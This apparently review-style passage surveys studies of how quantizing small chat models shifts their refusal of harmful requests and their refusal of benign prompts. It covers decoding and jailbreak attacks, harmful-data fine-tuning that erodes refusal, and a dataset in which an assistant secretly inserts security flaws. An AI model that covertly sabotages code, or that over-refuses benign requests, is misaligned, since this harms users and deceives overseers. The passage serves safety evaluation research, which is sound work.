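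- Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested eight models below two billion weights on all 520 AdvBench requests. They used two common methods, LLM.int8() at eight bits and NF4 at four. They compared each build with its original prompt by prompt, with significance tests, and had two people label 100 replies to check the automatic scoring.

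The table below shows both changes for selected builds, in percentage points except for BERTScore and AlpacaEval, which use their own scales. In HaluEval, a model must pick the correct answer over a made-up one.

| Audit | Build | Change in safety | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadadekar | Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | refusal −68.2 | BERTScore +8.5 |
| | Llama 3.2 1B, AWQ | refusal −61.8 | BERTScore +8.3 |
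| | Phi-2, GPTQ | refusal −55.5 | BERTScore +3.2 |
| | Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | refusal −22.7 | BERTScore −0.8 |
| | Mistral 7B, GPTQ | refusal −12.3 | BERTScore −0.3 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B, Q2_K | refusal −12.3 | BERTScore +2.4 |
| Kharinaev and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, AWQ 4-bit | marked loss | HotPotQA −1.2 |
| | Mistral 7B, QUIK 4-bit | large loss | HotPotQA −19.9 |
| Chen, Zhang and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, AWQ 4-bit | ASR +12.6 | AlpacaEval −3.0 |
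| | Gemma 7B, AWQ 4-bit | ASR +8.5 | AlpacaEval −1.1 |
| Prasad and Pal | SmolLM3 3B, AWQ 4-bit | ASR +17.5 | |
| Abbas and colleagues | SmolLM2 1.7B, NF4 | refusal −18.5 | HaluEval +9.7 |
| | Gemma 3 1B, NF4 | refusal −6.2 | HaluEval +0.6 |
| | Qwen2.5 0.5B, NF4 | refusal +1.0 | HaluEval −8.8 |
| | Qwen2.5 1.5B, NF4 | refusal −0.8 | HaluEval −5.4 |

### Refusal falls while quality holds

Kadadekar calls a build a hidden danger if refusal drops by at least ten points while quality improves or stays within two points of the baseline. Nine builds meet this definition, including seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds. A tenth narrowly misses it on quality.

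By the judge's labels, methods that use about the same number of bits differed widely in how much they changed refusal. The refusal rate changed by as much as 56.8 points in an AWQ build, but by no more than 2.7 points in any of the six Q4_K_M builds. Kadadekar still rejected one of those six, so a Q4_K_M build is not necessarily safe. The results also depend on the scorer. For Mistral 7B in Q4_K_M, the judge and a search for refusal phrases gave refusal rates 65 points apart. The losses of up to 68.2 points in the table come from a separate "direct refusal" score, apparently based on phrases.

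The choice of scorer also matters for builds near the edge of the category. Llama 3.2 1B in the 3-bit format Q3_K_S counts as a hidden danger because its direct refusal score fell by 13.6 points, but by the judge's labels no Q3_K_S build changed by more than 8.2 points. Even so, Kadadekar reports that none of the ten builds changed category after Claude's relabelling.

A more serious problem with the AWQ and GPTQ results is that the quantized builds and their baselines may have run in different software. The audit contains 45 quantized builds and one baseline for each of six models, but the builds ran in three programs: GGUF in llama.cpp, AWQ in AutoAWQ and GPTQ in AutoGPTQ. At least some builds were therefore compared with an original that ran in a different program. Programs can differ in how they format a conversation or in their default system prompt, and Peng and colleagues found that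 some models' refusals depend heavily on the system prompt. The quality scores also suggest such a difference. Llama 3.2 1B's BERTScore rose by more than eight points with both AWQ and GPTQ, although rounding to four bits is unlikely to make the model much better at answering questions. Running each original in every program used for its quantized builds would separate the effects of quantization from those of the software.

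Kadadekar also reports that each of the 36 pairings of a quality score with a safety score is positively correlated in some models and negatively correlated in others. Noise alone would usually produce such a split in any one pairing, because if the two scores were unrelated, the correlations in six models would all have the same sign only about 3% of the time. The result still supports testing safety directly, because a quality score that is unrelated to refusal can't replace a test of refusal.

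In *Q-resafe*, the AWQ builds refused fewer harmful requests, with little loss of helpfulness. The paper gives an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.3% for the original Llama 2 and 42.4% for the 4-bit build, but these figures aren't comparable because the second comes from a decoding attack, which varies the sampling settings to get a harmful answer. Under that attack the original already had an ASR of 29.8%, so quantization added about 13 points. At eight bits the ASR was 39.1%, so a rounding error roughly 17 times smaller produced about three quarters of that increase. This is hard to explain if the size of the rounding error drives the damage, and the paper doesn't report how much the ASR varies between repeated runs.

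Kharinaev and colleagues found that quantization methods can rank differently on accuracy and safety. Among the 4-bit versions of Llama 3.1, AWQ kept the most accuracy on HotPotQA, losing 1.2 points, but became markedly less safe on the study's open-ended questions. QUIK, another 4-bit method, lost 2.9 points on HotPotQA but very little safety, and it refused more reliably than AWQ.

### Both fall, or only quality falls

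Some quantized builds lose both capability and safety. In Kadadekar's audit, Qwen2.5 1.5B lost both quality and refusals with AWQ and with GPTQ. Mistral 7B with QUIK lost 20 points on HotPotQA and was the weakest 4-bit Mistral build on safety. An ordinary quality check would catch builds like these, so they are less of a concern to someone deploying a model. They are also weak evidence about whether safety or capability is more fragile, because both have already failed.

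Chen, Zhang and colleagues report losses in both safety and capability for three methods that train the model during quantization, using ten example conversations. With harmless examples, quantizing Llama 2 to 4 bits raised its attack success rate (ASR) from 0.3% to 16.9% with LLM-QAT, 18.5% with AQLM and 42.3% with QLoRA, while AlpacaEval scores fell by five to seven points. With examples designed to make the model comply with harmful requests, the ASR reached 71% to 85%.

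Most of this damage probably comes from the training, not the rounding. The 8-bit builds trained on harmless examples had attack success rates of 15.1%, 17.1% and 41.7%, almost the same as the 4-bit builds, despite far smaller rounding errors. Fine-tuning moves the weights in a direction that the examples determine. These results are therefore better evidence about fine-tuning than about quantization.

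Quantization can also reduce capability without measurably changing refusal. With NF4, three of the models that Abbas and colleagues tested (Qwen2.5 0.5B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B) did significantly worse on HaluEval with no significant change in refusal. One reason may be that AdvBench can't detect a moderate weakening of refusal in Qwen2.5 1.5B, which refuses 99.8% of the requests at full precision. If the model's tendency to refuse is much stronger than those requests require, it can weaken moderately without changing the refusal rate.

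The capability result in that comparison is no more reliable. SmolLM2 1.7B's gain of about ten points on HaluEval appears when the model rates each answer separately, with an adjustment for answer length. Without the adjustment, the gain is 0.8 points. When the model chooses between answers labelled A and B, it loses 13.6 points. The same build could therefore appear to lose safety while keeping its quality, or to lose both, depending on the scoring method.

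Prasad and Pal found little sign that quantization generally makes models less safe. Quantizing to four bits left the attack success rate unchanged or lowered it in seven of nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3 3B, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. With 2,000 replies per setting, that rise is too large to be sampling error unless the replies come from very few distinct prompts. SmolLM3 was also the least safe model before quantization, which suggests that already unreliable refusals are the easiest to lose. Raising the sampling temperature made the models' decisions much less stable, but it didn't systematically add to the effect of quantization.

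This is hard to reconcile with Kadadekar's losses, since both audits use AWQ at four bits. The difference could come from the models, the calibration data or the software, and neither audit isolates any of these. Abbas and colleagues' results fall between the two. At four bits, refusal dropped significantly in four of their eight models and rose significantly in none.

The phrase detector measured a 4.7-point drop in refusals across all eight models. Abbas and colleagues used the human labels to correct this to 3.6 points (95% interval 2.8 to 4.4). The share of replies that gave harmful help rose by 2.6 points (1.7 to 3.5). These narrow intervals depend on the assumption that people would judge a given category of reply the same way whether it came from the original or the 4-bit model. The estimated rise would vanish if the share of harmful replies within each category were 2.6 points lower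 at four bits, and the labelled sample is too small to rule this out.

### Refusal rises

Quantization can also make a model refuse more. SmolLM2 1.7B refused 10.2 percentage points more of the AdvBench requests at eight bits than at full precision. The increase was 12.3 points when measured with WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognise refusals and harmful replies. At four bits, the model refused 18.5 points less. The effect on refusal can therefore change direction as rounding error grows, so a model that passes an audit at four bits may still behave differently from the original at eight.

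A model that refuses every prompt has an ASR of zero, so a lower ASR doesn't always mean a safer model. Abbas and colleagues therefore also tested the models on the 250 safe prompts of XSTest, which sound dangerous but have harmless answers. Across all eight models, 4-bit rounding barely changed the average refusal rate on these prompts, from 18.6% to 19.1%, but some models changed much more. Refusals rose by 22.4 percentage points in Qwen2.5 0.5B and 5.2 in Llama 3.2 1B, and fell by 15.2 in Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7.2 in SmolLM2 360M.

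The quantized Qwen2.5 1.5B refused AdvBench prompts at almost the same rate as the original model, but it was much more willing to answer prompts near the border between safe and dangerous. AdvBench can therefore miss changes in how a model handles borderline prompts. This change could be a useful improvement or the first sign of weakened caution, and finding out which would require testing the model on harmful requests of similar difficulty.

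*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) finds a similar split in newer models. When quantized to four bits, Llama 3.2 3B refused more harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, while Qwen3 4B refused fewer. An audit that reports only the change in attack success rate (ASR) would make the Llama model look safer, even though part of the change is a greater reluctance to answer anything that looks suspicious.

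### Why calibration can miss refusal

Calibrated methods preserve what the calibration data exercises. GPTQ tries to minimise the reconstruction error

Σ ‖Ŵx − Wx‖²

where W is a layer's original weight matrix, Ŵ the rounded one, and the sum runs over the inputs x that the calibration text produces. If one input in a thousand comes from a harmful request, doubling the squared error on those inputs raises the total by only 0.1%. The method will accept that in return for a slightly larger saving elsewhere. If the text contains no harmful requests, errors that affect only refusal cost nothing at all.

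Perplexity can also barely change when a model stops refusing. Suppose rounding lowers the probability of the word that begins a refusal from 0.9 to 0.4 and gives 0.6 to a word that begins an answer. A model that always picks the most likely word now complies. Averaged over a thousand words of text, this change raises perplexity by about 0.08%.

*The Channel Geometry of Refusal* reports a real example, though from rounding the KV cache (the stored intermediate results that a model reuses while generating text) rather than the weights. Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose only 3%. The paper's explanation is that rounding harms refusal most when the channels that carry it overlap with those containing unusually large values, which a quantizer has to accommodate. This resembles the example of the stretched group of weights.

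Kadadekar looked for a similar effect in the weights. In the AWQ and GPTQ builds, the neurons that respond most differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons. But the ratio was about the same whether or not a build had lost its refusals, so it doesn't explain why some builds lost them.

Calibration could change refusal without a noticeable change in perplexity or general quality scores, but this does not show that it harms refusal more than skills. Calibration text may contain as few competition mathematics problems as harmful requests, so quantization could damage either ability. To show that calibration is responsible, one would need to quantize the same model twice with the same method and number of bits, adding refused harmful requests to the calibration text in only one of the two runs.

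### Protecting and restoring refusal

Methods for preserving safety intervene either during quantization or after it. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, intervene during quantization by protecting the weights that matter most for fairness and safety. Kadadekar's review cites two other methods: one adds a safety term to the objective that quantization minimises, and the other combines quantization with renewed safety training.

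*Q-resafe* repairs a model after quantization. It uses the original model to build training examples, with the original's refusals as the target. It then applies direct preference optimization, which trains the model to make a preferred reply more likely relative to a rejected one. It updates only the weights it identifies as critical for safety, to avoid disturbing the model's other abilities. Chen, Zhang and colleagues report that this restores safety to the level of the original model while keeping its usefulness.

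A successful repair shows that a quantized model has enough precision left to refuse properly, but not that quantization damaged refusal in particular. The repair is additional safety training, so it could also make the unquantized model refuse more. A fair test would apply the same repair to the unquantized model and check how often both models refuse safe prompts. That check matters most for builds like those of Qwen2.5 0.5B, which already refuse far more safe prompts than the unquantized model. Teaching them to refuse more would lower their attack success rate but make them less useful.

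### What changing the number of bits cannot separate

In Kadadekar's GGUF builds, the largest change in refusal by the judge's labels stays below three points from eight bits down to four, then rises to 8.2 points at three bits and 16.4 at two. This resembles the flat centre and steep edge of a safety basin, but each reduction in bits changes the direction of the perturbation as well as its size, so the builds do not lie on a single line outward from the aligned checkpoint.

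Reducing the number of bits changes the direction of the rounding error across the weights as well as its size. In the group of weights from −0.08 to 0.07, four bits round a weight of 0.047 to 0.05, an error of 0.003. Three bits give eight levels about 0.021 apart, and one of them is near 0.049, so the error is only about 0.002. Most weights get larger errors at three bits, but some get smaller ones, and the errors of others change sign. If a model refuses less at three bits than at four, the cause could be the larger overall error or its new direction. Comparing methods at the same number of bits has the same problem, because AWQ and GPTQ are designed to shape the error in different ways.

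Few audits include a null comparison, a harmless change that shows how much the results would vary anyway. Abbas and colleagues made one by changing only which prompts the model processed together. With LLM.int8(), which rounds activations as well as weights, regrouping the prompts changed 57% to 119% as many HaluEval answers as quantization did. For SmolLM2 1.7B, it also changed 35 of 520 refusal labels, though the overall refusal rate barely changed. Regrouping had almost no effect with NF4, which leaves activations unrounded.

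That comparison measures instability in running the model, not the effect of an arbitrary change to the weights. Measuring that effect requires a control with an artificial weight error of the same size as the quantization error. Without this control, a 12-point drop in the refusal rate of a 4-bit build could be specific to the rounding method, or any error of that size could cause it.

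## Rounding error against random error of the same size

The audits lack a control with an artificial weight error as large as the rounding error. Ege Kaya used such errors to test refusal in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, a November 2026 preprint. Kaya knew of only one earlier comparison for refusal, which used plain random noise and covered only the first token of each reply.

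### Matched noise and general performance

The method comes from research on capability. In *What Makes Quantization for Large Language Models Hard?*, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2024) rounded the weights and activations of four pretrained models to eight bits. They replaced the rounding error in each matrix with artificial error of the same size, and scored the models on Lambada, a test of predicting words in a passage. The artificial error did about as much damage as rounding in two BLOOM models, and much more in two LLaMA models.

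The shape of the noise made little difference: bell-shaped noise, evenly spread noise and errors of one fixed size with random signs gave similar scores. Which values received the large errors mattered much more. Errors proportional to each value did the least damage, while errors that were largest on the smallest values almost destroyed performance, even though the overall size of the error was the same. Overall size alone therefore doesn't predict the damage, even to general performance. Gong and colleagues did not test safety, and because they disturbed activations as well as weights, their results don't isolate the effect of weight error.

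### How Kaya matched the errors

Kaya tested three chat models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, with three to four billion weights each. The main 4-bit builds divide the weights into groups of 64 and round each weight to the nearest available level. If W is the aligned checkpoint's original weights and E is the rounding error, the real 4-bit build is W + E. Kaya also made a mirror build, W − E, and two scaled builds, W + ½E and W + 2E. All four builds lie on one straight line through W.

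A weight of 0.034 rounds to 0.03, an error of −0.004. For this weight, the mirror build stores 0.038, the half-size build 0.032 and the double-size build 0.026. No real quantizer would produce these values, so Kaya stored all the artificial builds at 16 bits. As a check, Kaya added the real error to the 16-bit weights, and this copy behaved very much like the quantized build.

Six further builds randomize the error. Three shuffle the rounding errors within each group of 64 weights, and three replace them with Gaussian noise of the same norm in each row of the matrix. In a typical matrix, the norm of the rounding error is about 9% of the norm of the weights, or roughly α = 0.09 on the relative scale that Peng and colleagues used for random noise. Llama 2's safety basin was still flat at that level.

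Kaya compared each build with its original on the same prompts in two settings. In the first, the model received 562 harmful requests, each with the start of a compliant reply that it had to continue. This tests how easily refusal fails without its usual opening. In the second, the model received 400 jailbreak prompts and began the reply itself. A larger language model judged whether the content of each reply did what the prompt asked, fully or in part. Kaya calls the change in the share of such replies the "shift".

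### Why labels change when the rate does not

Kaya first measured how much the labels change under 8-bit rounding, which should hardly matter. The 8-bit builds predicted ordinary text almost exactly as well as the originals. Running the original weights twice gave identical text in the two models Kaya checked, so the software added no variation. Even so, with the compliant opening supplied, only 8% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies, 35% of Llama's and 7% of Qwen3's matched the original's token for token. The judge's label changed for 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts, respectively. The rate of harmful replies shifted by only +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 percentage points, and all three intervals include zero.

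The models always chose the most likely next token. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny error can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the reply then follows from the new token. Many replies were close to the boundary between complying and refusing, so a single early token could decide the label. For Qwen2.5-3B, the label changed on 9.6% of the 562 prompts, or 54 replies, but the net shift was only 0.7 points, or four replies. About 29 replies must therefore have become harmful and 25 harmless.

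Rounding can also change a model's answers to ordinary questions with little effect on its accuracy. Khan and Allan Kevin T (2026) found in *One Model, Two Precisions* that an 8-bit copy of Qwen3-0.6B changed 5.0% of its multiple-choice answers, while its accuracy went from 49.6% to 49.5%. The changes occur mostly where the original model's confidence is low. In one model tested for *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), the original gave its top answer a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of questions. Those questions accounted for all the answers that changed in one 8-bit build and 98% of those that changed in another.

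*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) models quantization as adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to a decision margin m, so the decision flips with probability Φ(−|m|/σ). In reward models, which score the replies of other models, at least 88.9% of flips had margins smaller than 2σ, as the formula predicts. The formula worked less well for language models used as judges. With one 4-bit method, Qwen2.5-3B changed 37.6% of its judgments instead of the predicted 23.6%, partly because some decisions flipped at margins of 3σ to 5σ. Rounding error evidently doesn't always behave like Gaussian noise.

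A changed reply to one prompt is therefore poor evidence that quantization has weakened refusal. It is more useful to measure the net change in refusals over many prompts and compare it with the change that an 8-bit build produces.

### Two shifts in opposite directions

At four bits, one model became less safe in one setting, and a different model became more reluctant in the other. The table shows the shifts in percentage points, with 95% intervals unless marked 90%.

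| Model | Harmful replies, compliant opening supplied | Compliance with jailbreak prompts | Refusal of benign prompts in jailbreak style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 [2.8, 9.8] | −2.3 [−6.5, 2.0] | −1.0 [−4.8, 2.9] |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 [−3.0, 3.0] (90%) | −10.3 [−14.0, −6.2] | +5.7 [1.4, 10.0] |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 [−3.6, 0.4] (90%) | +3.8 [0.2, 7.5] | −8.6 [−13.3, −4.3] |

When Qwen2.5-3B was given a compliant opening, the share of its replies that the judge scored as harmful rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. Human labels showed a much larger rise of 19.4 points, with a wide interval of 6.0 to 33.4. One reason for the difference is that Kaya cut replies off after 128 tokens, which affected 85% of the 4-bit build's replies. The human labelers counted a reply as harmful once it had clearly started to give the requested content, whereas the judge usually did so only if the content itself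 appeared.

Much of the uncertainty in the human estimate comes from sampling. Kaya labelled all 101 pairs of Qwen2.5-3B replies where the judge had labelled the two builds differently. In 34 of those pairs only the 4-bit build's reply was harmful, and in nine only the original's was. That difference of 25 prompts contributes about 4.4 points. The other 15 points come from 50 labelled pairs that represent the remaining 461 prompts. Half of those 50 pairs each represent nearly 16 prompts, or 2.8 points, so a few labels can change the total substantially. Kaya was also the only annotator, though the labelling pages hid which reply came from which build. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, but its direction is well supported, because Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, also found an increase, of 11.0 points.

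Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of the jailbreak prompts at full precision and 34.8% at four bits. Kaya first saw this drop on 200 development prompts and then confirmed it on the 400 new ones. The 8-bit build showed no clear change (−1.3 points, interval −3.8 to 1.0).

The 4-bit Llama model also refused more benign prompts written in jailbreak style, with the rate rising from 9.5% to 15.2%. Refusals of plainly worded safe requests hardly changed (−0.4 points, interval −4.8 to 3.6), so the extra refusals seem to depend more on a prompt's style than on its content. The jailbreak-style result is exploratory because Kaya neither planned the test in advance nor corrected it for multiple comparisons.

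Qwen3-4B had no statistically significant shift in either main setting. Its increase of 3.8 points on jailbreak prompts had an interval just above zero, but was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Compliance rose by 10.0 points on the development prompts and by 3.8 points (1.8 to 6.0) on SORRY-Bench, a separate set of requests that models should refuse. A small weakening of refusal remains plausible.

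### Mirrored, shuffled and scaled errors

Kaya ran the full set of controls for the two clear shifts. The table gives the change in harmful replies for Qwen2.5-3B and in compliance with jailbreak prompts for Llama-3.2-3B.

| Error added to the original weights | Qwen2.5-3B, compliant opening | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 [2.8, 9.8] | −10.3 [−14.0, −6.2] |
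| Mirror | −3.0 [−6.0, 0.0] | +3.7 [−0.2, 7.8] |
| Shuffled, three draws | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian, three draws | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Mean of the six random draws | +0.4 [−2.1, 2.8] | −1.1 [−4.0, 1.8] |
| Half the real error | +2.7 [−0.5, 5.9] | −5.8 [−9.2, −2.2] |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 [6.4, 14.9] | −17.8 [−22.5, −12.8] |

On average, random errors as large as those from 4-bit rounding did not make Qwen2.5-3B noticeably more harmful or change Llama's compliance. This is consistent with a safety basin that is flat at its centre, although the interval for Qwen includes a rise in harmfulness of nearly three points.

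Individual random errors could still change compliance substantially. One Gaussian error made Llama 6.5 points more compliant (interval 2.2 to 10.8), and one shuffled error made it 7.3 points less compliant. These opposite results fit the earlier expansion of a loss into slope and curvature, in which the slope term cancels only when averaged over draws.

The mirror builds separate the two terms. Half the difference between the real and mirror shifts is the part that changes sign with the error. It is +4.6 points (2.8 to 6.4) for Qwen and −7.0 (−9.1 to −4.9) for Llama. Half their sum is the part that is the same for both signs. For Llama this is −3.3 points (−6.6 to 0.0), or up to a third of the shift, so Llama may also have a weaker tendency to comply less, whichever sign the error has.

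When the direction of the error was held fixed, the models' behavior changed almost linearly with the error's size. Each additional unit of E raised Qwen's harmful replies by about 4.6 points and lowered Llama's compliance by about 7.2. Llama showed little sign of a flat basin in this direction, since half the rounding error already lowered its compliance by 5.8 points. Because this change was toward refusal, it counts as instability rather than a loss of safety.

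### How unusual the real rounding error is

Kaya classifies both shifts as "rounding-specific", meaning that they depend on the particular rounding error, not just its size. The evidence for this is good, but it is weaker evidence that rounding errors as a class affect refusal more than random errors do. The random draws also moved behaviour, and if the model's response is nearly linear, the mirror of almost any error would have the opposite effect.

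In each model, the real error produced a larger shift than any of the six random draws. An ordinary draw would have a one in seven chance of lying furthest in a given direction in one model, and a one in 49 chance in both. But Kaya ran the full controls only where the real build had already shown a clear shift, which makes an extreme result more likely. The real build was 5.8 points above the random average for Qwen (3.0 to 8.7) and 9.1 points below it for Llama (5.9 to 12.3). These intervals come from resampling prompts, so they don't include the uncertainty from having only six random errors.

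Results from other 4-bit methods support the view that refusal is hard to predict from the number of bits. AWQ reproduced the Qwen shift (+4.8 points) but not the Llama one (+1.0). GPTQ reduced Llama's compliance by 5.2 points. Q4_K_M produced no significant shift in either model, although it changed 15.8% of Qwen's labels and 11.5% of Llama's. The small net effect agrees with Kadadekar's results for that format.

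The result for MXFP4, another 4-bit format, is hard to explain by the direction of the error alone. MXFP4 made Llama 16.0 points less compliant, a larger drop than the default build's, even though its error is nearly at right angles to the default one, with a typical cosine of 0.07. The two errors could affect refusal through different weights, or Llama could have a general tendency toward refusal that six random draws were too few to establish. MXFP4 didn't shift Qwen2.5-3B when the compliant opening was supplied.

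A similar experiment on a harmless behaviour suggests that this isn't unique to refusal. In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, Masud and Shefa (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to name the panda as its favourite animal. The training data was number sequences that never mentioned pandas, written by a copy of the model that had been told to prefer them. The trained models answered "panda" with a probability of about 55%, compared with 17% for models trained on neutral sequences.

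Two 4-bit methods with errors of almost equal size changed this preference in opposite directions. HQQ raised the gap between trained and neutral models to about 1.3 times its original value, while NF4 reduced it to 0.3 times. Four shuffles of the HQQ errors gave values from 0.22 to 1.58. The real error was not an outlier here, since one shuffle strengthened the preference more. Models trained to a similar level on text that openly mentioned pandas varied much less, from 0.64 to 1.19 across the real, negated and shuffled HQQ errors. How a model learned a behaviour may therefore affect how much rounding changes that behaviour. Masud and Shefa caution that the number-sequence training also made larger changes to the weights, which could explain the difference instead.

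### Movement along the refusal direction

Kaya also looked for the shifts inside the models, using the refusal direction, along which the activations for refused and answered requests differ. For each build, Kaya measured how far the activations had moved along this direction at the point where the model starts writing. Compliance should fall when they move toward refusal and rise when they move away from it.

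The real errors moved both models' projections in the expected directions. Qwen2.5-3B's fell by 0.80 with the compliant opening supplied, and Llama's rose by 0.13 on the jailbreak prompts. In the mirror builds, both projections moved the opposite way. Qwen's projection fell further as the real error grew, by 0.36 at half size, 0.80 at full size and 2.16 at double size.

These movements still didn't reliably predict behaviour. One Gaussian error lowered Qwen's projection by 0.66, nearly as much as the real error, without making the model clearly more harmful. On jailbreak prompts, the projection of the same 4-bit Qwen build fell further, by 1.42, with no significant change in compliance. Llama's double-size error produced the largest drop in compliance, but moved the projection by 0.33 in the direction that should go with more compliance. The rank correlation between projection and behaviour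 was −0.44 across 15 Qwen builds (p = 0.10) and −0.54 across 14 Llama builds (p = 0.047). Both correlations have the expected sign, but the projection could not replace a behavioural test.

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports a closer connection when the KV cache is rounded instead of the weights. At one critical layer, the error's projection onto the refusal direction was 8.2 times larger in one model than in another. This result compares different models, so it could hold even if the projection is a poor guide to differences among builds of the same model.

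### Likelihood is not task skill

Kaya measured capability by the likelihood each build assigned to the original model's replies to 200 harmless prompts. In Llama, half-size error lowered the log-likelihood by only 0.005 nats per token, which raises perplexity by about 0.5%, but it had already lowered compliance by 5.8 points. An ordinary perplexity check would probably miss such a change.

The reason may be that the two effects grow at different rates. Doubling the error roughly doubled the shift in behaviour but increased the loss in likelihood four- to eightfold. The mirror errors also reduced likelihood, by 0.131 nats in Qwen and 0.061 in Llama, although they moved compliance in the opposite direction. Likelihood therefore behaves as if it were near a maximum, where a small error in any direction lowers it only slightly. Compliance changes roughly in proportion to the error, so for a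 small enough error its change will be easier to detect.

Much of this contrast comes from the text chosen for the test. A model already assigns a high probability to its own replies, so almost any change to the weights will make them less likely. Scores on arithmetic or factual questions need not follow the same curve. *Bits or permutations?* (Khan, Logesh L and Misri, 2026) reports that rounding Qwen3-0.6B to six bits raised multiple-choice accuracy by 1.8 points (1.0 to 2.5), which shows that a small error can also raise a capability score.

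At four bits, the same model's accuracy fell from 49.4% to 35.1% with rounding, and to 38.6% and 33.4% with two draws of Gaussian noise of matched size. Khan and Allan Kevin T also found large losses from both kinds of error on a larger set of questions. Accuracy was 36.8% with rounding. With matched noise, it averaged 38.4% when they set the noise's size for each whole matrix and 30.6% when they set it for each group of weights.

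These losses and Kaya's near-zero random averages don't establish that skill is more fragile than refusal, because Qwen3-0.6B is about five times smaller than Kaya's smallest models. Size matters a lot here, and the version with 1.7 billion weights lost only 5.6 points of accuracy from 4-bit rounding. Neither study by Khan's group tested refusal. Kaya replaced the originally planned MMLU test with likelihood and ran no task benchmark, so Kaya's study cannot rank safety against task skill. Running MMLU and GSM8K on the same real, mirrored, random and scaled builds would show whether those scores also move in both directions, and whether they change before refusal does.

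## Interpolation and movement toward other models

Interpolation moves a model's weights, θ, toward a second set of weights, θ′, that training produced, whereas rounding moves them in a direction that nobody chose for its effect on behaviour. Researchers test the mixtures (1 − t)θ + tθ′ for values of t between 0 and 1. Values above 1 or below 0 continue the line from θ to θ′ past one of its ends, which researchers call extrapolation.

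The gap between safety loss and capability loss is much larger along some of these lines through weight space than under noise or rounding. Which of the two fails depends on the line, though, and experimenters often pick a line for its effect on refusal.

### What a trained direction adds

Training changes the weights in small steps, most of which improve the model's output on some set of examples. The total change, θ′ − θ, therefore has a consistent effect on behaviour, while random noise has hardly any. A random direction is almost at right angles to the steepest one, so in a model with seven billion weights, a random step must be about 100,000 times as long as a step in the steepest direction to have the same first-order effect.

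*BUMP* (2026) studies a slight rise in accuracy partway between two trained networks, using small image classifiers. To test whether the second network's training matters, the experimenters reversed the change in each weight with a probability of one half. Every weight still moved as far, but about half moved away from the second network's values. Averaged over 50 pairs of networks, moving toward these scrambled targets changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Like Kaya's shuffled rounding errors, this control keeps the sizes of the changes but destroys their pattern.

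### From the chat model back to the pretrained one

Peng and colleagues tested models along the straight line between the weights of the pretrained Llama 2 7B and those of its chat version, again with 80 AdvBench requests. They used both plain text and the chat template, the fixed layout and system prompt that the chat model expects. In both formats, the ASR was much lower at the chat end. With the template, it also stayed flat for some distance from the chat model. This surprised them because a little fine-tuning can destroy refusal, so they had thought the ASR might rise sharply close to the chat model.

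The results are less reliable at the pretrained end of the interpolation. With the chat template, the pretrained model's attack success rate was below 100% partly because it repeated the system prompt, which the phrase detector counted as a refusal. The curve therefore makes the pretrained model look safer than it is.

Peng and colleagues' experiment shows that refusal in Llama 2 survives a partial reversal of its chat training. It can't show whether arithmetic or knowledge would survive longer, because they did not measure capability between the chat and base weights. Their MMLU scores all come from moving the weights in a random direction.

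Peng and colleagues compared two fine-tuned versions of the chat model. The first was trained only on harmful examples, and its attack success rate (ASR) on the full AdvBench list was 95.4%. The second was trained on the same number of harmful examples plus an equal number of safe ones, and its ASR was 0.2%, the same as before fine-tuning. They then plotted safety on the plane through the chat model and these two versions. The ASR climbs quickly as the weights move from the chat model toward the first version, but stays low toward the second. The width of the safety basin around the chat model therefore depends on the direction in which its weights are moved.

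### Fine-tuning directions in Qwen2.5-7B

Chen et al. measured both safety and skill along lines of this kind, starting from Qwen2.5-7B. They rescaled each difference θ′ − θ to the typical length of random noise, so a given α moves the weights as far as random noise with σ = α would. The curves can therefore be compared with the random-noise curves for the same model.

They took the first three directions from:

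- an official version of the model that its developers had trained further, Qwen2.5-7B-1M;
- a version fine-tuned for one pass on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers;
- a version fine-tuned briefly on harmful data from AdvBench.

The curves for movement toward the official version looked much like those for random noise, with safety intact inside the basin and lost outside it. The basin was narrower and steeper in the Alpaca direction. Safety collapsed almost at once in the harmful-data direction, while arithmetic, coding and general knowledge held up about as well as under random noise.

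In another, better-controlled pair of directions, one came from code examples in which an assistant secretly inserts security flaws, and the other from secure answers to the same prompts. An earlier study had found that training on the insecure code makes models give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the safety basin was significantly narrower along the insecure direction than along the secure one, whereas the MMLU basin was similarly wide along both. Because the prompts were the same, the difference in safety must come from the answers.

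However, MMLU is a lenient test of skill on those two lines. Coding is the skill most likely to suffer, because insecure code is bad code, but Chen et al. compared only AdvBench and MMLU. A HumanEval curve would be more informative, preferably with a check for security flaws, since a program can pass its tests and still be insecure.

The rescaling can also extend a line far beyond the model that defines it. Noise with σ = 0.003 has a length of about 251 in this model. The official version lies 152 from the original, equivalent to σ of about 0.0018, so the line toward it connects two working models separated by a distance comparable to the length of the noise. But one Alpaca run ended only 3.14 from the original, and a run on harmful data ended 0.071 away. If Chen et al. plotted these runs, a length of 251 is 80 times the distance to the Alpaca model and about 3,500 times the distance to the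 model trained on harmful data.

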